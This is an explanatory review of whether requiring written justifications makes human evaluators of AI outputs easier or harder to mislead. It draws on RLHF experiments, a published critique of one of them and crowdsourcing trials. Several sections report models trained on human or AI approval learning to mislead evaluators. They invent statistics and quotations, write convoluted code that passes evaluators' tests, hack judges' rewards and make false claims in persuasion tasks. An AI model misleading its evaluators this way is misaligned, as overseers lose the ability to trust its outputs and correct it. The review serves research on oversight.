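# Whether requiring written justifications makes human evaluators harder or easier to mislead

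## What evaluators are asked to write and what it means to mislead them

People judge the outputs of AI systems to train and test those systems. An evaluator reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and decides whether it is correct, scores it, or picks the better of two. Some organisations that collect these judgments ask only for the verdict, while others also require evaluators to justify it in writing. Having to explain an approval seems likely to make evaluators look harder before giving it. But it could also make them easier to mislead, because a well-argued wrong answer gives them a ready-made explanation, and people who have written down reasons for a view may hold it more firmly. No known experiment has compared evaluators with and without written reasons on outputs that a model has learned to make convincing. Most of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as paid annotation,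 the psychology of accountability (the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgment to someone else) and professions whose members must give reasons.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

The usual way to turn human verdicts into a change in a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline:

1. A language model produces one or more outputs for a prompt.
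2. An evaluator rates them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings in two common formats: a score from 1 to 7 for a single response, and a choice between two responses with "equal" allowed.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. It can then score far more outputs than anyone could pay people to read.
4. Developers adjust the original model, now called the policy, so that it produces outputs to which the reward model gives high scores.

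For choices between two responses, a standard training objective, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, set out alongside several variants, is to minimise

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the response the evaluator chose, y_r is the one the evaluator rejected, r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. It has no term for correctness, so if the evaluator picked a wrong answer because it read well, training raises the score of that answer, and probably of other answers that read well in the same way.

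Step 4 searches for responses that score highly. The simplest version, which Bansal and colleagues used, generates 64 candidate responses and keeps the one that scores highest. If most of the 64 are plainly wrong and one is wrong but persuasive, the persuasive one has a good chance of being kept.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct outputs, but checking correctness takes experts working without time limits, which is rarely practical at scale. Instead, they collect ratings from people in a hurry and train the policy on the scores of a reward model that imitates those ratings. Hurried people miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The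 reward model learns the same biases, and the policy can exploit them to score higher. In the paper's experiments, evaluators approved a larger share of wrong outputs after RLHF than before it.

Developers can bypass human raters where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that many other tasks, such as writing an engaging story, have no automatic check. Their dataset of over 40,000 comparisons drew on more than 6,400 annotators.

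### Forms of written justification

The most familiar form of written justification is free text. In the 2025 guidelines from Wang and colleagues, annotators score each response on several scales, write 50 to 250 words to justify the helpfulness score, and then 10 to 50 words to justify their ranking of the two responses. The ranking explanation must open by stating which response is better and by how much. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts but must leave the links out of their explanations, so a later reader cannot easily tell whether an annotator checked a fact or guessed.

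An excerpt rationale is a narrower format in which the evaluator copies a passage from the material being judged. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) had paid workers rate how relevant web pages were to a search topic and paste in two or three supporting sentences. Kutlu and colleagues preferred excerpts to free text because software can compare excerpts from different workers and filter out suspect judgments. Excerpts work well when the answer appears on the page, but poorly for errors of omission, because the evaluator can't copy text that is missing.

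A list of faults prompts the evaluator to look for what is wrong. The same 2025 guidelines include tick-boxes for incorrect information, missing key information, contradictions, unwarranted refusals and several other defects. Ticking a box takes less work than writing a sentence, but it commits the evaluator to a less specific claim. A stricter version would require the evaluator to name the error and say where it is.

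Evaluators could also write both the best case for approving an output and the best case for rejecting it. Of the four formats, only this one requires an evaluator who likes an answer to write something against it. None of the annotation schemes described here uses this format.

Developers often collect reasons for purposes other than catching errors. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues added them to make their data easier to interpret. Bansal and colleagues included an explanation box in a small qualitative study but removed it for large-scale collection. The reasons people write are also not always about whether an answer is correct. When Wang and colleagues searched the ranking explanations in their 2025 dataset for keywords, 49.4% contained a word related to correctness, 49.5% one related to clarity or coherence, and 31.2% one related to length or detail. Keyword counts miss a lot, and the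 explanations averaged only 215 characters. Still, evaluators can meet a requirement to give reasons by writing that an answer is clear and thorough, as persuasive wrong answers usually are.

### Timing, readers and the time limit

A written justification can have different effects depending on when the evaluator writes it. An evaluator who writes before reaching a verdict can still change course while writing, but one who writes afterwards is explaining a decision already made. Requiring the explanation to begin with the verdict pushes evaluators towards the latter, even if both fields are on one screen. Evaluators can also give reasons both before and after deciding. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), three annotators marked the relevant words in five pieces of evidence, then chose a label for a claim, then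 briefly explained their choice. Sometimes the evaluator makes no decision at all. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) notes that many existing collections of rationales came from annotators who received the correct label in advance and only had to find support for it. Such data reveal little about whether giving reasons improves a verdict.

It also matters whether evaluators expect someone to read their reasons. Kutlu and colleagues ignored the excerpts in one design, and in another had a second worker read each excerpt and confirm or revise the rating. They had reason to expect some benefit even from unread excerpts, because inventing a plausible excerpt for a random answer should take about as much effort as doing the job honestly. That reasoning applies to lazy or cheating evaluators, but applies less to an honest one who was misled by a persuasive argument.

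Expecting someone to read the justification introduces a different mechanism, because people adjust to their audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know their audience's views and have no earlier commitment to defend will take the low-effort course of adopting a view the audience will accept. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The exception he described applies only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. An annotator who suspects that the client likes long, confident answers does not meet those conditions.

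Writing a justification can also take time away from checking the answer. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words). Few people could read the passage in that time, let alone check an argument against it. The same screen had a box labelled "Your reason" under the verdict options. If typing two sentences takes 45 seconds of the three minutes, evaluators lose a quarter of their checking time. Extra time for writing would avoid that loss, but a trial that gave it only to the people writing reasons could not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the extra time. Wen and colleagues did not run a version without the box, so their results cannot show whether it helped, but evaluators who had a place to write reasons still approved many wrong answers.

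The justifications discussed here are reasons that evaluators write themselves, not explanations supplied by an AI, though researchers call both "rationales". *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports an experiment on AI-written rationales. People rated how plausible an answer was, read a rationale written by a language model, and rated the answer again. The rationales swayed their ratings, so the explanation was part of what could mislead the evaluator. The two kinds can be hard to separate in practice, since an evaluator can take reasons straight from the output. The 2025 guidelines forbid annotators to copy AI-generated text, but a paraphrase is hard to catch.

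### Measuring whether evaluators are misled

Determining whether someone has been misled requires knowing the right answer. Researchers call the answer they treat as correct the gold label. In Wen and colleagues' study, the gold labels for the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit, and those for the programming problems came from tests, with an average of 34 per problem.

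The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve. It is the most direct measure of being misled, and on its own it is not enough, because anyone can bring it down to zero by rejecting everything. Two further terms deal with this. Discrimination is how well an evaluator tells correct outputs from wrong ones, whatever his or her general leniency. The approval threshold is how convinced the evaluator must be before approving. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, measures discrimination as

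d′ = z(approval rate on correct outputs) − z(approval rate on wrong outputs)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. A d′ of 0 means evaluators approve wrong outputs as often as correct ones.

Take an invented trial with 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. Evaluators who give only a verdict approve 80 of the correct outputs and 50 of the wrong ones. Evaluators who must also write reasons approve 65 and 32. The false positive rate has fallen by 18 points, which sounds like success. But:

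- without reasons, d′ = 0.842 − 0 = 0.84
- with reasons, d′ = 0.385 − (−0.468) = 0.85

The evaluators became stricter and hardly more discerning. They let through 18 fewer wrong outputs and turned away 15 more correct ones.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the verdicts are for. If approval releases an output into use, and wrong outputs do serious damage, losing 15 good ones may be acceptable. In training, however, requiring reasons barely increases the policy's incentive to be right. If each approval is worth one point of reward, a correct output earns on average 0.30 points more than a wrong one when evaluators don't give reasons, and 0.33 points more when they do.

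The trial is also too small to measure discrimination well. With 100 outputs of each kind and independent judgments, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.19, so two groups would have to differ by about 0.5 for the difference to be statistically significant. The fall in false positives would be significant, so a real study of this size could report fewer errors while having little power to detect whether evaluators had become better judges.

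The formula for d′ holds only if evaluators' impressions of correct and wrong outputs are equally spread out; otherwise, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Graded answers help to check whether the spreads are equal. Wen and colleagues asked for confidence in five steps from 0% to 100% and counted anything above 50% as approval. Under that rule, a reason box that only made evaluators less confident, moving them from 75% to 50%, would lower the false positive rate. When evaluators choose between two responses, there is no approval threshold. If exactly one response is correct, the share of right choices already measures discrimination, provided evaluators do not favour one position on the screen.

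### Two rival hypotheses

The scrutiny hypothesis predicts that evaluators who have to write reasons will look for evidence. This search tends to reveal problems with wrong outputs but not with correct ones, so evaluators approve fewer wrong outputs and roughly as many correct ones, which raises d′.

On the rationalisation hypothesis, evaluators form an impression first and then write whatever supports it. A persuasive wrong output both creates the favourable impression and supplies the supporting words. Approvals of wrong outputs rise, d′ falls, and evaluators probably become more confident in their mistakes. Invented figures for the same 200 outputs show how these outcomes differ from a mere change in leniency:

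| Effect of requiring reasons | Correct outputs approved (of 100) | Wrong outputs approved (of 100) | d′ | Right verdicts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no reasons | 80 | 50 | 0.84 | 130 |
| Stricter only | 65 | 32 | 0.85 | 133 |
| More lenient only | 90 | 67 | 0.84 | 123 |
| Scrutiny | 80 | 32 | 1.31 | 148 |
| Rationalisation | 80 | 60 | 0.59 | 120 |

The evaluators who only became more lenient approve more wrong outputs than those who rationalise, but they distinguish right outputs from wrong ones as well as the baseline group does. A study that reported only false positives would therefore make the lenient evaluators look more misled than those who rationalise, when they are less misled.

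The hypotheses also differ on which errors matter. If evaluators rationalise, requiring written reasons should do the most harm when wrong outputs come with the best arguments, and little harm when the errors are clumsy and give evaluators no arguments to reuse. A trial that used only clumsy errors could find a substantial gain from written reasons and still be a poor guide to their effect on outputs from a model trained on human approval.

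Requiring written justifications may lead evaluators to scrutinise an output or to rationalise their judgement of it, depending on the conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. With written justifications, scrutiny seems more likely when evaluators write before deciding, have time to check and do not know what their reader wants to hear. Rationalisation seems more likely when they write after deciding, in a hurry, while they can still see the output's argument.

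## How training on human approval can produce outputs that mislead evaluators

The harm rationalising could do depends on whether training on human approval produces well-argued wrong outputs, and on how often people believe them. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Wen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, which involved about 150 hours of work by human evaluators. The study bears on written justifications because the evaluators had a place to write down their reasons, although it was designed to study something else. Another team has since found serious faults in how the researchers trained their reading model, which weaken some of the conclusions much more than others.

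### The tasks and the training rewards

Wen and colleagues compared a model's outputs before and after RLHF on two tasks. For reading comprehension, they used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages. They cut each question's four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a collection of coding problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests.

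Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers with arguments and Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems, then applied reinforcement learning to both.

Of the three quantities that the paper keeps apart (correctness, human verdicts and the automatic score that stands in for them), only the automatic score shaped the models in the main experiment. It came in three versions:

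- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human evaluations of answers and arguments. An earlier study of AI debate had collected these without a time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt and choose the better of two models' responses.
- For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

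A pilot study supports using two easy tests as a substitute for a human evaluator. People who judged programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each. The two-test reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49, so a person's approval was better evidence that a program passed two easy tests than that it worked.

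### The evaluators and their pay

The evaluators for the reading task were 35 people from Upwork, a website for freelancers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests. The researchers drew 250 questions per task. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

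A correct verdict on a reading answer earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, pay also depended on stated confidence: $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong verdict at 75% and $1 for a wrong one at 100%. Suppose an evaluator's verdict has probability p of being right. Then the expected pay is

- at 100% confidence: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p
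- at 75% confidence: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Claiming to be certain earns more on average whenever p, the evaluator's chance of being right, is above 1/6, so an evaluator who cared only about money would always claim certainty, even when guessing. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities. The scheme paid evaluators for being right but not for the reasons they wrote.

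### What happened to the verdicts

Evaluators approved far more wrong outputs after training, under all three rewards:

| Task and training reward | False positive rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Change in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
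| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, so a developer who relied on human ratings would have mistaken the result for a clear improvement.

To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Their sampling method implies about 100 such questions in each comparison. If one evaluator judged each output, the standard error of each difference is about 7 points, and the increases are roughly 2.7 to 3.5 times that. The rates do seem to have increased, but the exact size of the increases is less certain.

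A higher false positive rate could just mean that evaluators became more lenient. The published changes are enough to check. Every approval is of either a correct or a wrong output, and every error is either a wrong output approved or a correct one rejected. Measured as shares of all outputs, it follows that

wrong outputs approved = (approvals + errors − correct outputs) / 2

With the general reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which accounts for all but 0.1 of the 9.4-point rise in approval. If evaluators had only lowered their approval threshold, they would have approved more correct answers as well. For programs, wrong outputs again account for nearly all of the rise if correctness stayed about the same. With the task-specific reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points, while approvals of correct answers fell by about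 5. Evaluators became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones in all three cases. The rationalisation hypothesis would predict this if better arguments make rationalising easier, but it would also be expected if the errors simply became harder to find.

The evaluators who judged answers from the task-specific run had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

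The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% in programming (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049), so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes on both versions of the model. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more, and more varied, tests. Evaluators therefore made more mistakes while working at least as hard. If written justifications help by making evaluators work harder, as is commonly argued, the extra work would have to go into checks that the output does not already pass.

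Evaluators also became more confident, marking more of the wrong reading answers as correct with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because people who know a problem is hard hesitate to call any solution free of bugs.

### Training on correctness instead

To test whether the cause was reinforcement learning in general or the flawed reward, Wen and colleagues retrained the model, rewarding it only for correct answers, and had evaluators judge its answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the reward that imitated human judgment.

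In the programming task, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. In the reading task, by contrast, the model was not rewarded for arguing well, its explanations were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counts as withholding approval, part of the low false positive rate for reading probably reflects a general reluctance to approve anything. Weak arguments left evaluators undecided even though they had the passage in front of them and the model was right more often than before, so they seem to have judged the argument at least as much as the answer.

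### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence fitted its answers better. For example, when asked why a doctor could examine Parks, an alien living on Earth, without becoming suspicious, both versions chose the wrong answer, that Parks had too strong a disguise. Both quoted the doctor calling Parks a fine specimen of a healthy human being. An evaluator rejected the first version's answer because the evidence did not support it. The trained version set the quotation in a smoother account of the visit, and an evaluator accepted its answer.

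Other outputs quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch than invented quotations, because an evaluator who looks them up will find them. The trained model also argued more consistently for one option. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its mistakes tended to be confined to a single step of an otherwise orderly argument. In an answer about academic journals, every sentence but one followed from the last, and an evaluator described the logic as reasonable.

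The wrong programs misled evaluators in a different way, by passing the evaluators' own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them. In one case, the evaluator caught the program written before training, which passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but missed the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The earlier program had a small, clearly named function in which the mistake was easy to see. The trained model's program had nested loops and no such function, so the evaluator relied on running tests, and the program passed them all. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern across the wrong programs, which had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow after training. The trained model's programs also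 crashed less often at the edges of a list, an error evaluators usually looked for first.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the scrutiny hypothesis. An evaluator who wrote "I ran four tests and the program passed them" would give an honest, specific reason based on a real check and still be wrong. A justification can show that the evaluator checked the work without showing that the check could have exposed the error.

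### The reasons that evaluators wrote

The reading form had a box for reasons. Wen and colleagues also collected reasons for verdicts on programs, though their published picture of the programming form shows no such box. They do not say that evaluators had to write anything, or report how many did or how much they wrote.

The researchers read the written reasons, at least while training the evaluators. They hired 45 people for the reading task and had each judge ten practice arguments. After reviewing the verdicts and reasons together, they dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model, which left 35. For the programming task, they cut the group from 20 to 10, removing people whose submissions looked like ChatGPT's writing or whose tests were careless. The evaluators in the main experiment had therefore already shown some ability to disagree with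 a model. The false positive rates might well have been higher with an ordinary crowd of raters.

Even so, these evaluators approved 65 to 70% of the wrong reading answers in the comparison after training. For example, in response to a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the output supported the wrong option with a long quotation full of figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the output and wrote that the "statement and statistics in the article indicate that the answer above is correct".

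This justification credits the article with statistics that, according to the researchers, the output had invented. It looks good because it cites evidence and gives its location, and the evaluator would have had to search the article for the figures to discover the error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the same problem with references. It points out that only checking reveals whether an answer that looks sourced actually is, and that collecting preferences usually leaves out this laborious step.

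The published reasons for rejecting outputs are more specific than those for accepting them. One evaluator explained that an argument first supported option A and then shifted to supporting option B. Another objected that being disoriented is not a sign of schizophrenia, because anyone can be disoriented. Evaluators who accepted outputs mostly praised the argument, calling it "relevant and logical" or saying it used convincing evidence. This difference is suggestive at best, because the researchers chose these cases to illustrate persuasion and did not count how many approving reasons relied on the output's own material.

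These reasons cannot show whether the box helped, because there was no comparison group without it. A false positive rate of 65% with the box would be an improvement if the rate without it were 75%, but a deterioration if it were 55%. The box alone also cannot explain why the rate rose after training, because it was on the form for both versions of the model. But it could have changed the size of the rise. If writing reasons helps people catch clumsy arguments but not polished ones, the box would have lowered the rate before training but not after, making the rise larger.

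### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the reported effect may come from bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment, and examined the code after noticing that their retrained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of answers.

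Chandna and colleagues found two main problems in the reading task. First, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but never the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. Second, the code cut the passages given to the policy to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened passages still contained enough to determine the answer, it judged that about 86 to 88% did not. Since the policy usually couldn't know the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the policy could improve its scores mainly by becoming more persuasive.

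The accuracy figures fit this account. Chandna and colleagues put the original model's accuracy on two-option questions at about 52% before training and 50% after it, so the model was close to guessing throughout.

They then reran the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. When they gave both models the full story, used a newer policy (Llama 3.1) and prompted it to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The policy learned to answer correctly when correct answers were possible and the reward model could recognise them.

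In a third run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompt but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not reappear. So missing text cannot be the whole explanation, although they attribute the effect entirely to it in their summary. Either the newer model or the new prompt also made a difference, and they lacked the computing budget to find out which. Their test was also narrower than the original claim, because they looked only for falling accuracy. A model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat would still mislead people.

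The biggest gap is that the researchers did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody knows how many of those a person with three minutes would approve. The researchers also did not test the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason it would avoid the same faults. In programming, the code truncated roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The researchers doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

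*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* first appeared in December 2025, together with a reply from Wen's team. The team wrote that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They meant the experiment as a "model organism", a constructed example of a bad behaviour that researchers can study, and said nobody had prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. They also argued that the setup was realistic because shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software and many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

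That last argument is partly convincing, because many real raters do judge answers without opening the source. But even a hurried rater can look up one quotation, which a reward model without the passage can never do. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier debate research, judges who lacked the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The paper itself also presents the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, and readers took it that way. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), written before the critique, cites the figures as showing a "performance illusion" in standard practice.

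The study's reading result is now weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and neither its 24-point figure nor any similar one should be applied to current products. The programming result is stronger, though it comes from one small model and ten evaluators. The measurements of people still hold, whatever produced the outputs. Evaluators who had the passage, a financial incentive to be right and a place to explain their judgments approved many more wrong outputs from the trained model than from the untrained one. That finding matters more for judging written justifications, because it shows the problem that justifications would have to overcome.

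The critique also suggests a limit on what justifications could do. The corrected run removed the problem by giving the reward model the evidence and letting the policy use it. Asking raters for reasons does neither if they still have no time to read the source.

### Later experiments with AI judges

The closest later experiments used an AI judge instead of a human evaluator. They provide no direct evidence about people, but they show whether optimising for approval still favours convincing errors when the policy has access to the whole problem.

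Training on a judge's approval has produced misleading outputs in several experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model from the same family as the judge. Without an opposing critic, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. A model rewarded for correct answers reached about 77%. Judges can miss even simple errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

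A more demanding audience may not prevent this. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports on models trained to argue for conviction in games based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Training increased their use of false information and misrepresentation, especially when the simulated listener was harder to persuade. If requiring written justifications only made evaluators stricter, a model trained on their judgments might also make more false or misleading claims.

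Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, comes nearest to the original design. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school math problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training on those verdicts raised the approval rate from 72% to 94% and the false positive rate from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval was not inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points, much as it did when Wen's team trained on correctness.

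Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by stopping it from reasoning step by step. In a separate test where it could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between approval and accuracy shrank to about 9 points. This agrees with the corrected reading experiment. A model that can usually find the right answer gives evaluators fewer wrong answers that they could mistake for right ones.

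Another of Zhou's tests bears on when evaluators should write. Working through the problem helped the judge only when the output had not already shaped its work. Telling the judge to recompute the answer as part of its check left the false positive rate at 72%. Requiring it to commit to its own answer first, and to accept the output only if the two matched, cut the rate to 1.2%, even with the output still in view. A judge that works independently approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%.

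People may not improve as much, because the judge could solve nearly all of these problems by itself. An evaluator without time to read the passage may have no answer to commit to before reading the model's argument.

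## Effort and the search for evidence: trials with paid annotators

Some evaluators approve wrong outputs because they barely look at them. Annotators paid a fixed sum per item earn more per hour by clicking faster, and a buyer without gold labels can't easily tell a careless verdict from an honest mistake. Asking for a reason means careless annotators have to put effort into faking one. McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, in *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, also expected the fear of getting caught to deter carelessness, because a reason is easier to check than a bare verdict.

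How much a required justification discourages cheating depends on what workers have to write. Suppose an honest verdict takes 27 seconds and a blind click takes 3. A cheat then earns nine times as much per hour as an honest worker. If the form also requires two sentences from the page, a cheat can finish in perhaps 10 seconds by pasting in the opening lines, while an honest worker needs about 29, so the cheat earns only about three times as much. The requirement also makes honest workers in a hurry look for a relevant passage, and they may notice something that changes their minds.

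### An experiment with 700 web pages

Kutlu and colleagues ran the fullest test, first published in 2016 and expanded in 2020. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, without screening them. Each worker saw a search topic and a live web page and rated the page's relevance on a four-point scale, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". The 700 pages came from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search engines. TREC's assessors had already graded the pages, and the researchers used those grades as gold labels. The pages might have changed since then, so one researcher judged 200 of them again without seeing the grades, and agreed with 95% of the grades on whether a page was relevant.

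Five workers judged each page in each design, which gave 3,500 judgments per design. In one design they only rated the page, and in another they also pasted in a supporting excerpt. The researchers ignored these excerpts when scoring, so requiring them could help only by changing what workers did or which workers took part.

| Measure | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
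| Accuracy of one worker, three grades | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five, relevant or not | 84% | 92% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five, three grades | 74% | 84% |
| Agreement between workers, relevant or not | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The workers who only rated pages did badly. Since 54% of the pages were relevant, a worker who called every page relevant would have scored 54%. On the three-grade scale, these workers scored only one point above the 46% they would have got by answering "not relevant" every time. Anything that made them look at the page could therefore help a lot, probably more than it would help competent and motivated evaluators.

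The improvement looks like better discrimination, although Kutlu and colleagues did not publish false positive rates. If neither group was biased towards or against answering "relevant", d′ rose from about 0.77 to 1.68. Leniency alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the workers who only rated pages would have had to accept about 99% of relevant pages and 74% of irrelevant ones, or be about as extreme in rejecting pages.

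The agreement figures are harder to trust. They use Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when workers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Voting improves accuracy only when workers disagree, so a large gain from voting implies frequent disagreement. Given the accuracy figures in the table, kappa under simple majority voting could be at most about 0.43 without excerpts and 0.64 with them, well below the published values. The researchers took votes on the four-point scale, so ties may explain part of the mismatch. Accuracy and agreement were both higher with excerpts, but the size of the gain in agreement is doubtful.

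Kutlu and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, in which marking rationales doubled annotation time for three trusted annotators. On Mechanical Turk, providing excerpts slowed workers down at first, but those who did at least 20 tasks ended up only two seconds slower per page. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that judging a page takes the same mental work with or without an excerpt, and that the excerpt makes this work explicit. But if workers were already doing that work, they should have been about as accurate without excerpts, and they were 15 points worse. Either the workers who gave no excerpts used their 27 seconds for something less useful than reading the text, or they were different kinds of workers from those who gave them.

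### Better thinking or fewer careless workers

Asking annotators for excerpts could raise accuracy because the same people put in more thought, or because careless people quit. Either is good enough for someone buying labels, but only more thought would help evaluators who are already conscientious, such as those in Wen and colleagues' study.

By a rough calculation, carelessness could explain the whole gain only if half of the ratings made without excerpts were random clicks. This assumes that excerpts did not improve anyone's thinking, and that the workers who only rated pages were a mixture of honest people, who were right 80% of the time, and random clickers, who were right 50% of the time. An even split between the two gives the 65% average. That is a lot of random clicking, but not absurd for an unscreened job that paid 5 cents a page.

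Kutlu and colleagues checked whether the excerpt task had attracted more experienced workers, meaning those who completed 20 or more tasks. They had lost some of their data by then, so the check used only 43% of it, just under 1,500 judgments per design. Experienced workers did about three-quarters of the tasks in both designs. Their accuracy was 63% without excerpts and 78.5% with them, compared with 61.5% and 74.7% for less experienced workers. A larger share of experienced workers therefore can't explain the gain.

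Careless workers leaving could still explain the gap. Workers counted as experienced only after 20 tasks, and people willing to copy text from 20 pages at 5 cents each may be more careful than those willing to click through 20 ratings. A few busy, careless workers in one design could also have produced much of the gap. Each design had about 415 workers, and the 8% who were experienced, around 33 people, did roughly half of all the judgments.

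Pay is another possible confound. Both tasks paid the same in the main study, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that workers who expected the excerpts to take longer may have avoided the task, abandoned it or rushed. Their pilot study paid 10 cents for the task with an excerpt and 5 cents for the task without, and it found essentially the same trends. Equal pay is therefore less likely to have caused the result. However, higher pay may attract better workers, and the pilot's gold labels conflicted with both the crowd's judgments and a researcher's.

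I would put some of the gain down to each cause, but the data cannot give the proportions.

### Having a second worker check the excerpt

In a third design, one worker rated the page and pasted in an excerpt. Four reviewers then saw the page along with the rating and excerpt, which were attributed to someone called Tom. They confirmed or changed the rating and explained why in their own words.

The excerpt sometimes revealed a mistake that a rating alone would have hidden. One worker, judging a page for someone who wanted to adopt a dog, rated it "definitely not relevant" but pasted in a passage about dogs that needed new homes. A reviewer noticed the contradiction and changed the rating to "definitely relevant".

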